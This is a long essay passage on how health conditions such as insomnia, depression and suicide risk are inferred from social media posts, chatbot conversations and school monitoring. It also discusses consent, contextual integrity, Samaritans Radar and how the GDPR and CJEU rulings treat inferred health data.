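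An offer like this doesn't show how the broker decided who had insomnia or whether the broker was right. The list could come from a survey, a pharmacy purchase or a model's prediction, and the buyer may not know which. The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* describes one seller of such lists, Datamasters, a Texas firm that bought and resold contact details for millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions.

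### Conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots things they would never post. Someone who wouldn't tweet about insomnia may tell a chatbot that they haven't slept properly for weeks and describe everything they have tried. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the content and ads people see. According to MacRumors (2025), users in most countries could avoid this only by not using the assistant, though the change did not apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

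Meta (2025) promises not to use conversations about health, religion, politics and certain other topics to show people ads. To keep that promise, its software must infer which conversations are about health. This is easy when someone writes "My insomnia is back", but harder when they ask for blackout curtains or for something dull to listen to at four in the morning. The promise refers to ads and does not clearly cover the posts and videos that Meta recommends.

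OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and $8-a-month versions, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it can choose ads based on the current conversation, past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user. Advertisers don't see the conversations and receive only the total numbers of views and clicks.

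OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal or mental health. When the test began, it also excluded health companies from advertising, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, but some may be eligible if they meet strict criteria, according to an OpenAI help page. The rule on ad placement doesn't settle whether a conversation about insomnia can influence an ad shown the next day beside a conversation about holidays. The feared harm has not yet been documented, and both companies have at least made public promises that a regulator or journalist could test.

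### How an ad could exploit a bad night

Strümke and colleagues call a person vulnerable if a lasting condition or a passing state of mind makes it particularly hard for them to choose freely and consider the consequences. They argue that software can exploit such a state even if nobody intended it to. A recommendation system is designed to increase a measure such as clicks or time spent. If people with depression spend longer on hopeless posts, the system shows them more of these posts, even if it has no variable for depression, and this may deepen their depression.

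Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people who see an ad for a sleep supplement buy it, but 20 in 1,000 do if they are scrolling at 3 a.m. and have just paused over a video about exhaustion. Software designed to increase sales will learn to show the ad to the second group. This will double sales per ad shown, even though 98% of the people selected don't buy the supplement, and even if most of them are night workers or new parents rather than people with insomnia. An advertiser can therefore make money from a signal far too weak to diagnose insomnia, because showing the ad to someone who won't buy loses little.

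Sleeplessness and low mood may also weaken a person's resistance to bad offers. Strümke and colleagues give the examples of shopping to relieve sadness and gambling online during the risk-taking phases of bipolar disorder. They cite a study in which 29% of patients with depression also had an impulse-control disorder. This makes exploitation plausible, but it doesn't show that any company's software has caused it.

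They also cite an experiment, published in 2014, in which Facebook changed how many emotional posts users saw and then measured the emotion in what those users wrote. From this and other research, they conclude that companies already use models to change people's emotional states. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because its effects were very small and Facebook neither selected vulnerable people for it nor tried to sell the participants anything.

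Strümke and colleagues propose three questions for finding out whether a system exploits a condition: do its data contain enough information to reveal the condition, does it treat people with the condition differently, and has it formed an internal representation of the condition? To answer them, an auditor would need access to the system and a group of users whose health is known. Outsiders rarely have either, which is one reason the evidence on exploitation comes largely from leaks and testimony.

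### Looking for people at risk of suicide

Facebook has offered suicide-prevention tools for well over a decade. At first it relied on users to report worrying posts. In 2017 it added software that searches for such posts in most of the world, but not in the European Union.

As Facebook described it in 2017 and 2018, the software scores the words of a post and of the comments under it, since replies such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" are strong signs that friends are worried. It was trained partly on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged not to be serious, which helps it recognise a joke about dying of homework. It combines these scores with other features, including the day and hour of the post, because experts had told Facebook that suicidal thoughts are common in the early morning and on Sundays. This is one of the few systems in which posting at 3 a.m. is known to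 count towards a serious decision about an individual, though only together with the words.

Trained reviewers read the posts that Facebook's software flags. They can dismiss the alert, have Facebook show the person a helpline number or a suggestion to contact a friend, or call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. Samaritans Radar, a short-lived British app from 2014, alerted a person's Twitter followers instead.

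Facebook reported that its software led to more than 100 "wellness checks" by emergency services in one month of 2017. In November 2018 it announced that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people over the previous year. These totals show how often alerts led to action, but not how often the alerts were right. Judging that would require knowing how many of the people Facebook flagged were in danger, how many people in danger it missed, and what happened to both groups, none of which it published with the totals. Even good follow-up data would be hard to interpret, because a person who is alive a month after a police visit may have been saved by it or may never have been in danger.

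There is still a good case for the system. Someone who posts a goodbye at 4 a.m. may get no reply for hours because their friends are asleep, while software can read the post at once. Many of these posts are also close to disclosures. A person who writes that they want to die has already told people, so passing the post to a trained reviewer is less intrusive than guessing at a secret from their use of pronouns. If the response is a helpline number, a false alarm causes little more than brief annoyance.

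A false alarm does much more harm when police come to the door. In the United States they are usually armed, and they may know little beyond what the company has told them. In one case that *The New York Times* reported in 2018, police acting on a call from Facebook made a woman go to hospital for assessment, although she told them she had no plan to kill herself and they had no easy way to find out whether that was true.

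Some police visits prompted by Facebook's alerts could turn violent. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to *The Washington Post*'s database of police shootings. That figure covers every kind of call and does not show that Facebook's alerts have led to any deaths. The risk is still a reason to send a mental-health team where there is one, and to call the police only in the clearest emergencies.

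A police visit can also leave a record. In 2014 Ontario's privacy commissioner found that some Canadian police forces routinely entered suicide attempts in a database that American border officers could search, and that those officers had used such entries to turn travellers away. Social media played no part in those cases, but an alert that brings the police to someone's home could lead to a similar entry and a refusal at the border.

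### Insurers and employers

In the best-known insurance case, a person rather than software examined the photographs. Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian on long-term sick leave for depression, said in 2009 that the insurer Manulife had stopped her benefits after seeing Facebook pictures of her on a beach and at a bar. Manulife replied that it would not end a valid claim solely because of something on Facebook. If Blanchard's account is right, the insurer inferred from the pictures that she was not ill. That evidence is about as weak as a late tweet, because people with depression also go on holiday and smile for photographs. An insurer could apply the same reasoning to someone claiming for severe insomnia who posted cheerfully at nine every morning.

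In 2016 the British car insurer Admiral planned to offer discounts to young drivers who let it analyse their Facebook accounts for signs of conscientiousness, such as short, concrete sentences and arrangements to meet at an exact time. Facebook blocked the plan just before its launch. Conscientiousness is also one of the three traits from which Sakib and colleagues predicted insomnia, so an insurer's score for careful driving might partly reflect the same words used to predict insomnia. Admiral's scheme was voluntary and would only have lowered prices, but a discount for some customers can leave the others paying relatively more.

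Kim notes earlier reports that data brokers have sold personal information to health insurers and that companies have secretly used such data to estimate people's health costs. These reports make it reasonable to fear that an insomnia label could affect someone's premium, but they are not evidence that this has happened.

In 2018, a start-up called Predictim offered parents hiring babysitters a scan of the sitters' social media accounts, which rated their risk of drug abuse, bullying and having a bad attitude. Parents received a score with little explanation. Facebook and Twitter restricted the company's access after newspapers reported on it. Predictim did not rate insomnia or depression, but a model that gives people worse scores for negative language would probably give worse scores to many people with depression.

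Employers seldom tell applicants why they rejected them, and applicants can't complain about a score they have never heard of. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that employers don't reject people because of such scores. If a night nurse applied for a day job and was rejected because her posts looked "erratic", she would most likely assume that another applicant was better qualified.

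### Schools

Many American schools pay for software that monitors pupils' school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. It scans essays, emails and chats, most of which were never public, so it resembles the study of teenagers' Instagram messages more than the studies of tweets. Figures on this monitoring are available, and some of its consequences have been documented.

In Lawrence, Kansas, a system called Gaggle flagged almost 1,200 incidents in ten months, the Associated Press reported in 2025. School officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be no cause for concern, including more than 200 from homework. By their judgement, the system's positive predictive value was a little over a third. This is higher than the 19% calculated for the insomnia classifier, but staff still looked into the private writing of several hundred pupils for no good reason. Nobody knows how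 many pupils in trouble the software missed.

In the schools of Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations of children, about one for every seven alerts, according to the same reporting. Some of the children may have been in real danger, and the examination may have saved their lives. For others it may have been frightening and unnecessary, and could have taught them not to write down how they feel. It is impossible to say which group was larger without knowing how the children fared afterwards.

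### Governments

The most recent reporting on governments concerns political opinions, not health. *Stop the Chill*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in October 2026, describes several American programmes. In 2021 the Postal Service used AI tools to follow discussion of protests on Parler and Telegram. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors to monitor "behavioral and social media sentiment", and the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the accounts of foreign students with visas.

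Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to stop federally funded police forces from analysing the sentiment of whole populations. It worries that such software flags views instead of actions. The software could also confuse distress with hostility, because it typically sorts posts into positive, neutral and negative, and tweets about insomnia are often negative. A student who keeps writing that she hates everything because she hasn't slept might score much like one who writes that she hates the government. This fear is reasonable, but none of the programmes the group describes is known to have penalised anyone for seeming sleepless or depressed.

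### Harm from a wrong label and from a right one

A person with a false label may lose an opportunity, as the night nurse would, or have to put up with help they don't need, and they may find the label almost impossible to remove. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the supermarket chain Food Lion for its data on him and received a 32-page file that placed his household in a segment called "Tough Times". Experian, the credit company behind the segment, had described it in 2014 as older, poorer single people, typically in inner-city apartments. Bowers was married and comfortably off, and suspected that the location of his local shop had misled the company. He is not known to have lost anything because of the mistake, but he found it only because he had read about shopper data and asked for his own.

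Experian told The Markup that people can see, correct and delete their information as the law provides. To do that, they must know which company to ask, and the Xandr file alone listed 93 suppliers. If one company has already passed the label on to others, correcting its records may not correct theirs.

A label such as "propensity for insomnia" is also hard to dispute in principle. Bowers could prove an income figure wrong by showing his payslips, but a woman who sleeps soundly can't disprove a propensity, because the company can reply that she resembles people who sleep badly, which may be true. To correct the guess, she might have to give the company real information about her sleep.

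Even a correct label can do harm. It can reveal a condition that a person has told nobody about, for instance when an ad for antidepressants appears on a screen they share with a colleague. People who find out may treat the person differently, and sellers or swindlers can exploit the condition. Kim mentions earlier reports of brokers selling data to criminal scammers, for whom an accurate list of people with dementia is worth far more than an inaccurate one.

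Better models would therefore reduce the harm from false labels but increase the loss of privacy. If a classifier's positive predictive value rose from 19% to 90%, far fewer of the people it flagged would face treatment or suspicion for a condition they didn't have, but far more would lose control over a true fact about their health. A company that defends its profiling as accurate addresses only the harm from false labels.

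### What people then dare to post

People who expect to be profiled may also change what they write. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people who feel watched are less willing to publish critical opinions. There is some evidence of a similar effect on reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations about the extent of American surveillance. That study concerned government spying and a politically charged subject, so its findings may not apply to whether people would stop writing about sleep.

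People who stopped posting about insomnia for fear of being profiled would lose a place to vent and compare remedies, which is how many people in the study by Jamison-Powell and colleagues used Twitter. A person who thinks an employer's software might read "3am again, can't cope" has a reason not to post it, and so does a pupil who has seen a classmate taken away for an examination.

People with the most to lose would probably be the first to stop writing openly. De Freitas suggests that people who face prejudice may already have stopped. Crisis detection would suffer most, because it depends on people in danger continuing to write openly.

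## Consent when the posts are public

Researchers who study public posts rarely ask permission from the people who wrote them. McIver and colleagues, who compared Twitter users who complained of sleeplessness with users who didn't, saw no need to. They argued that Twitter exists so that anyone can read what people post, and that users agree to the collection, storage and disclosure of their public data under its privacy policy. Users who dislike this can make their accounts private, and the team studied only public accounts. They concluded that these users had no expectation of privacy. They added that such research doesn't generally count as research on human subjects, because it analyses data passively and in aggregate.

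Much of this argument is reasonable. Nobody asks people who write to a newspaper for permission before counting how many of their letters complain about trains. But the argument doesn't establish what people expect, because its premises cover only who could read the tweets and what a company's terms allowed.

### Who can see a tweet, and who does

Anyone could read a public tweet in 2014, but most tweets had few readers. A reply that began with another user's name appeared only in the timelines of those two users and people who followed both, according to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016). A tweet sent while most of the user's followers were asleep could easily go unseen. Someone with 40 followers who complained at 3 a.m. might reasonably have expected two or three people to notice.

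Researchers also collect far more of a person's posts than a casual reader sees. The insomnia model by Sakib and colleagues used about 2,400 tweets per person. Someone talking in a café knows that the next table can hear, but would be alarmed to learn that a stranger had written down everything they said there for three years.

Posts don't always stay public. McIver and colleagues lost 170 of their 2,000 users within four months because the accounts had closed or gone private. A researcher who had already downloaded those users' tweets could have kept them, even if the users no longer wanted them to be public. Twitter's *Developer Policy* (2017) required developers to make reasonable efforts to remove any content that a user had deleted or protected.

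### What the terms allow

*An Exploratory Study of Tweets about the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* (2022) concludes that Twitter's terms permitted its analysis, based on the company's privacy policy and its agreement with developers. The paper quotes the policy, under which people who post publicly direct Twitter to disclose their content "as broadly as possible". The policy also listed the date and time of each tweet as public.

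X (formerly Twitter) lets developers collect posts but limits what they may infer from them. Its *Restricted use cases* prohibits developers from inferring or storing information about a user's health, "including pregnancy". It also forbids individual profiling, background checks and insurance risk analysis, but allows aggregate analysis that stores no usernames or other personal data. X's *Developer Agreement* repeats the ban on health information and gives medical conditions and disabilities as examples.

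The rules are undated, so they may not have applied when McIver and colleagues or Sakib and colleagues collected their tweets. But the terms forbid developers to label individual X users as having insomnia, and anyone who now argues that the terms settle the question of consent has to accept that restriction.

These rules give users limited protection. They bind developers who use X's data, and a user may never learn that a developer has broken them. X also makes its own inferences. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in X's privacy policy that lets the company infer details such as users' age range from the information it collects.

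Accepting a platform's terms is also a poor substitute for agreeing to take part in a study. A research volunteer is normally told what the study is about and can refuse without losing anything else, whereas a Twitter user who rejected the terms had to give up Twitter. Making the account private cut the user off from strangers with the same trouble, and Twitter had no setting that kept public tweets out of health research.

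### A search through people's other accounts

To study whether insomnia was related to gender, Sakib and colleagues looked beyond users' tweets. They checked each user's profile picture and biography, then whether other people called the user "he" or "she". If that didn't settle it, they searched for the person's name and username on other social networks and looked at their photographs on Instagram or Facebook. They dropped anyone whose gender they still couldn't determine.

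Among the 511 women in the insomnia group, the team then picked out 35 whose tweets contained words such as "pregnant", "postpartum" and "cosleep". It described them as having insomnia caused by pregnancy or a recent birth. It estimated from their tweets when they had been pregnant, and used a program to find words that tended to occur together in tweets from that time. These included "breast", "nursing", "shame" and "hyperemesis", a severe form of pregnancy sickness.

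Some of these women had presumably announced their pregnancies on Twitter, but that did not invite strangers to work out the dates and label them with a sleep disorder that no clinician had diagnosed. Searching for people on other sites can also link identities they have kept separate. For example, a woman might complain about her sleep under a nickname on Twitter and use her real name and photo on Facebook.

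Twitter's 2017 policy allowed developers to link tweets to a person without opt-in consent if they relied on public data, or on data "that the individual would reasonably expect to be used for that purpose". It is unclear whether the condition about expectations also applied to public data. In its current guidance, X more plainly tells developers not to make a link that would surprise the user.

The article also reprints tweets word for word. A reader who pastes one into a search engine may find the account and learn that researchers labelled its owner as having insomnia. The team presents one of these tweets, an angry remark about a politician, as an example of neuroticism. The body of the article mentions neither consent nor ethical review.

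The team could have avoided most of this intrusion without weakening its main result. The prediction model did not use gender or pregnancy, and invented or paraphrased tweets would have illustrated the findings just as well.

McIver and colleagues were more careful. They published figures for groups, and the workers who rated the tone of the tweets didn't see who had written them. Their results were "in aggregate", but McIver read individual people's tweets and profiles to decide who belonged in the sleep group.

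### The norms of the setting

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains how using public information can still violate privacy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, people share information in settings that have their own norms, and a new use is suspect if it breaks those norms. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. To judge whether a use fits the norms, Nissenbaum asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and under what conditions it is shared.

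For a tweet about a bad night, the answers change once someone runs a classifier on it:

| | Complaint on Twitter | Insomnia label |
|---|---|---|
| About | The author | The author |
| Sender | The author | A researcher or company |
| Recipient | Followers and passing readers | Whoever runs the classifier or buys its results |
| Information | "3am again" | Probably has insomnia |
| Conditions | The author chose to post it and can delete it | The author doesn't know the label exists |

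Only the first row stays the same, so the theory explains why the women in the insomnia study might object to the use of tweets they published themselves.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when people disagree about the norms. Journalists often quote tweets, companies search them for complaints about their products, and many users know this. McIver and colleagues could reply that the norm on Twitter is that anyone may use anything posted there. Nissenbaum also accepts that a new use can be justified if it serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old practice did. Contextual integrity can therefore allow research on public posts, depending on what users expect and what the research achieves.

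### Inferences that people can't foresee

Someone who tweets "my insomnia is back" can expect readers to conclude that they sleep badly. But a model also uses frequent "no" and "I" as signs of insomnia, and people who post those words can't be expected to know that. If consent means agreeing to something one roughly understands, posting them isn't consent to the inference.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much a model can infer about someone who is trying to be discreet. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had a language model play each person in a conversation with a chatbot about feeling low. They told the model to keep personal details private and to be vague about anything too sensitive. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to recover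 21 facts, including the person's age, occupation, depression severity and medication use.

It could infer between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess at those facts was right 76.5% of the time. All but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Longer conversations didn't expose more, so saying less might not have helped.

The experiment is better evidence of what a model can infer than of what people fail to foresee, because no real person took part. The simulated user had the whole profile in its instructions, so it may have revealed details that a cautious person would withhold. People also reveal more in a conversation about their mental health than in most tweets.

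A platform could warn users that software may infer facts about their health. That would be more honest than silence, but users still wouldn't know which words matter or what the software would infer, so they couldn't decide what to hold back. People also draw conclusions about one another without permission, but a friend who notices that someone sounds tired doesn't usually keep a score for every acquaintance or share the scores.

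### When other people's data are enough

A model trained on people who disclose their health problems can also label a person who discloses nothing about their health. Even if all 820 people whose complaints helped train the insomnia model had consented, their consent would not cover the next person it scored. That person's silence can't prevent the model from being built if enough other people disclose their complaints.

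In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that predicting sensitive information about someone from data about many other people violates that person's predictive privacy if it is done without their knowledge or against their will and leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. Even an incorrect prediction can violate predictive privacy. On this view, asking each user to protect their own data can't solve the problem, because one person's willingness to share affects what companies can predict about everyone else.

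A doctor who estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack also relies on the records of thousands of strangers. Few patients mind, but they have usually come for advice, know about the estimate and can ignore it. Mühlhoff's definition doesn't rule out such estimates, because it depends on whether people know about a prediction, whether it is made against their will and what consequences it has. By the same definition, the insomnia model may not have violated the predictive privacy of the people in the study, if no decision followed from their labels. That would change if a relative or employer used the model to decide how to treat someone.

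### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 people objected strongly when the charity Samaritans drew inferences from posts that anyone could read. Samaritans, which runs a British helpline for people in distress, knew of people who had tweeted about suicide, received no reply and later killed themselves. On 29 October it launched Samaritans Radar, a free app built by the digital agency Jam.

A Twitter user could sign up for the Samaritans Radar app in two steps. The app then scanned the public tweets of everyone that user followed for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. Those who said yes could read advice on how to offer support. Samaritans (2014) described this as giving friends a second chance to see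 a tweet they might have missed.

Samaritans Radar scanned people's tweets without asking or notifying them. A subscriber who followed 300 people could add all of them to the system. By the day after its launch, the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts, according to *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), a petition by the technology writer Adrian Short that gained 1,253 supporters.

Many of the strongest objections came from people with mental-health problems. A subscriber didn't have to be a friend, so a stalker could receive an alert when their target was most vulnerable. A former Samaritans volunteer quoted by Responsible Data asked how people would feel if every "3am mental health crisis tweet" went to someone who wished them harm. Others said they would censor themselves or leave Twitter, where they had found support. According to the petition, some people had become reluctant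 to ring the helpline.

The app also raised many false alarms, since people write "help me" about everyday problems. Press reports suggested that only 4% of its alerts were genuine, though it is unclear where that figure came from.

Samaritans replied on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". Its director of communications pointed out that subscribers could have seen the tweets anyway. Joe Ferns, its policy director, had argued at the launch that failing to address distress online could drive such conversations underground. The charity also said that academics had helped develop the app, which it had tested for over a year. On 4 November it added a legal defence, which included the claim that lives were at stake.

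At first, only organisations that often used the trigger phrases could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets. After the complaints, Samaritans let individuals opt out too. But people could opt out only if they had heard of the app, and they had to give their details to the charity they wanted to avoid.

Jon Baines, a data protection specialist, suggested in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) that the app could monitor only people who had agreed to it. People who knew they had bad spells could then choose in advance to let their friends receive alerts. But very isolated people might never sign up, and they may need help most, which is a better argument for acting without consent than the fact that the tweets were public.

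Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launching it, and apologised a week later. Samaritans says it closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. It also spent six months consulting the public and privacy experts about emotional support online.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, rejected Samaritans' reasoning in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It wrote that people were unlikely to expect certain words in their tweets to trigger an email from the charity, and that such an email carried more significance than the tweet alone, especially if the person tweeting wasn't in distress. The regulator noted that most of the app's testers had some connection with the project. It concluded that the app had risked causing distress and probably hadn't complied with the law, although it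 knew of no complaint showing that anyone had come to harm.

Basu and Jones (2015), in *Samaritans Radar*, ask whether the app was the victim of a misguided privacy debate, and point out that more than 6,000 people a year in Britain die by suicide. The app ran for nine days, too short a time to show whether it could have prevented any of those deaths. But the charity had added a judgement to each tweet and sent it to a reader the author hadn't chosen, so the fact that the tweet was public wasn't enough to justify the alert.

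### What users say they accept

The people who objected to Radar may not have been typical of Twitter users. In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018), Fiesler and Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few knew that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers shouldn't do so without consent. Their answers also depended on who was doing the research, how, and on what subject. The survey was exploratory, but it is direct evidence against the claim that people who post publicly have no expectations about who uses their posts.

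Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017) surveyed 564 users in Britain for *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*. Most had little or no concern about university researchers using their data, but about four in five expected a researcher to ask before publishing one of their tweets. By that standard, the insomnia study's word-for-word quotations are harder to defend than its word counts.

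People also seem to distinguish between studying a population and picking out individuals. *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring* (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016) reports on five focus groups with 26 Twitter users, some of whom had a history of depression. Opinions varied, but participants were generally fairly positive about using public tweets to monitor a population's mental health, provided that researchers combined the results so that no individual was singled out.

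Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) asked 183 people, 114 of whom had experienced depression, about software that would identify users with depression from their posts and show them advertisements for mental-health care. Participants saw some benefits but didn't think these outweighed the risks to privacy, and most would have refused consent.

The two studies used different methods and participants, so comparing them doesn't measure how much more acceptable population research is. A majority also can't consent on behalf of everyone else. A person who would lose their job if their employer learned of their depression has more at stake than someone who has never been ill. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* argues that researchers should consider which inferences users think are appropriate, and that data aren't ethical to use in a prediction model merely because they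 are public.

### Asking first

The Bristol study of late-night tweeting shows that researchers can ask for consent. The cohort study that supplied its data collected tweets, going back to 2008, only from participants who had agreed to link their accounts. It withheld the text of the tweets from the researchers and rounded the times down, so a tweet sent at 21:08 appeared as 21:00.

Joinson and colleagues judged that this loss of precision was unlikely to have affected their results. Losing the text was a bigger problem, because they couldn't tell whether someone posting at 2 a.m. was complaining of insomnia or celebrating a goal. The protection is also imperfect, because few frequent posters share the same sequence of dates and hours. Someone with a copy of the public tweets might still work out whose record was whose, so the study also has to control who can see the file.

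Asking first also leaves researchers with a smaller and less typical group. In the cohort, 2,294 members had reported having a Twitter account. Only 623 of them, about 27%, linked it, and they weren't representative of the rest. The other 73% didn't necessarily all refuse, since some may have closed their accounts or ignored the invitation. A study that took everyone's public tweets without asking wouldn't have had this particular gap.

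Ding and colleagues needed teenagers' private Instagram messages, which are much more sensitive, and took more precautions. Participants downloaded their own archives and gave them to the researchers, who never logged in to anyone's account. Participants under 18 had to agree to take part and also needed consent from a parent or guardian. The consent forms explained what data the study would collect, how it would protect them and what the risks were. Of the 237 adolescents in the questionnaire records, 103 donated an archive, and the team could use 80 of those archives.

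Software removed the identifying details, replacing each participant's name with "SELF" and giving every friend a number. No researcher read the messages directly, but the team read some of the language models' written rationales, which described the messages' contents. The team acknowledged that removing names reduces the risk of identification but does not guarantee anonymity.

None of this meant that the other people in the conversations had consented. The 80 archives included messages exchanged with 7,970 other people, who wrote roughly 68% of all the messages. Some archives went back years, so something a friend confided in primary school could have ended up in a study of suicide risk. The friends had a stronger claim to privacy than people who tweet, because they had written to one person or a small group.

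To get the friends' consent, the team would have had to contact about 100 people for each participant, and each request could have revealed that the participant was in a study of depression and suicide risk. Deleting the friends' messages would have avoided the problem but made it impossible to study support or bullying. The team instead tried to limit everyone's exposure, which was a defensible compromise in a closed study. A company that wanted to screen teenagers' messages routinely couldn't rely on the same reasoning, because it would expose far more friends for as long as the screening lasted.

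### The public-health case for not asking

The case for using posts without individual consent is strongest when researchers want to learn about a population rather than individuals. McIver and colleagues compared Twitter with the main American telephone survey of health. The survey had response rates of 40 to 67% and didn't cover every state each year, and its reports were typically seven months old. The researchers' program searched for new tweets every 15 minutes. Faster figures could help a health department notice in time to respond if sleep was getting worse after a flood or a factory closure.

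Suppose the department counts tweets about sleeplessness in each county and keeps no names. The risk to any one author is tiny. To ask for consent, the department would have to find and contact every author, which would intrude on them more than the counting does. Those who agreed might also differ from those who didn't, as in Bristol, and that would make the count less accurate.

This reasoning depends on the count being informative, because even a small intrusion is hard to justify if the count can't improve any decision about public health. In 2014 only 23% of American adults who used the internet were on Twitter, and tweeting about insomnia or at 3 a.m. doesn't show that someone has the disorder. McIver and colleagues intended the method to supplement surveys, not replace them.

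Some population methods also label every person before adding up the results. The analyst then has, at least temporarily, a list of named people who supposedly have depression or insomnia, which somebody could steal or a court could demand. An analyst can reduce this danger by removing usernames at the start and deleting each label as soon as it has been counted. The argument for counting does not justify using the list afterwards to contact people, because most of the people surveyed by Ford and colleagues would have refused that kind of use.

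Public-health researchers are now also restricted by the price of tweets and monthly limits on how many they can collect. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that research institutions could once get unlimited tweets from Twitter's archive for free. The basic plan introduced in February 2023 charged $200 a month for 15,000 tweets. At that rate, the 2.8 million tweets that McIver and colleagues collected in four months would have taken almost 16 years and cost about $37,600. The company can still analyse every post, and it doesn't have to publish its findings.

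## What the law says about inferred health data

Suppose an advertising company infers from a nurse's posting times that she probably has insomnia, when in fact she works nights and sleeps soundly by day. In the European Union, the label is very probably health data even though it is wrong, and the company would need her explicit consent or another narrow exception to create it. In the United States, the label's legal status depends on where she lives, who holds it and how they use it.

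### The European prohibition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It also binds companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, including health data, unless an exception applies. The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Its definition of profiling expressly includes predicting a person's health.

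The exceptions in Article 9 include explicit consent for a specified purpose, medical care, and public-health work or scientific research that has a basis in law and proper safeguards. Another covers data the person has "manifestly made public". An advertising company can't claim to be providing care or doing public-health work, so it would need explicit consent or the exception for public data. It can't rely on its "legitimate interests", the justification companies give for much ordinary profiling, because that isn't one of the exceptions. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

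The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so a mother who pastes her adult son's posts into a chatbot and asks how he sleeps probably isn't breaking any data protection rule. The chatbot's provider still has to comply.

### Three rulings on indirect evidence

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled three times that Article 9 of the GDPR covers facts that someone has to deduce. This matters for posting times because they contain no explicit health information.

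In the CJEU's *Case C‑184/20* (2022), the head of a Lithuanian organisation that received public money had refused to file a declaration of interests, parts of which an ethics commission would have published online. The form asked for the name of their spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often infer the filer's sexual orientation from it. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a law firm's summary, the court held that Article 9 covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information.

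The court held that Article 9 of the GDPR does not require data to be linked more directly to health than to political opinions. The article's wording could suggest otherwise, because it refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health. The court rejected that reading, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data itself uses the word "reveal".

The CJEU's *Case C-252/21* (2023) arose after Germany's competition authority forbade Meta from combining people's Facebook data with records of their visits to other websites without their consent. As Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundeskartellamt* explains, such visits can produce special category data even if the user types nothing, whatever the company's purpose and whether or not the information is accurate. A company therefore can't avoid Article 9 by showing that its inferences are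 often wrong or that it wasn't looking for health information.

The most recent of the three, Case C-21/23 (2024), is known as *Lindenapotheke* after the German pharmacy involved. The pharmacy sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued it for processing customers' health data without proper consent. The court agreed that the orders were health data, since they linked a named person to a medicine and its uses. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* quotes the court as saying this holds even if the customer is ordering for someone else. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite because he thought the conclusions one could draw from an order were too hypothetical. MHC's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* reports that the court also repeated its earlier point about purpose and accuracy.

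A woman who buys sleeping tablets for her husband therefore has the same protection as a customer who takes them herself.

### Is the time of a post health data?

Under a literal reading of the rulings, almost every timestamp could count as health data, because a post at 3 a.m. might suggest poor sleep. Article 9 would then apply to nearly everything a social network stores. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, an analysis of the pharmacy case, warns that protection this broad may have unintended consequences for companies and far-reaching effects on the EU's economy.

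The court has not ruled on posting times, which are much weaker evidence than it had in its cases. A sleeping tablet has a listed use, but the hour of a tweet revealed almost nothing about sleep quality in the Bristol cohort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2021 guidelines on the targeting of social media users that a single record of a visit to a place of worship generally isn't special category data. It can become special category data if a company combines it with other data or uses it to put the visitor in a religious category.

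By the same reasoning, a company that converts posting times into the label "likely insomnia" is processing health data, because the label is a statement about the user's health, even if the evidence for it is poor. A platform that stores those times to show posts in order isn't processing health data.

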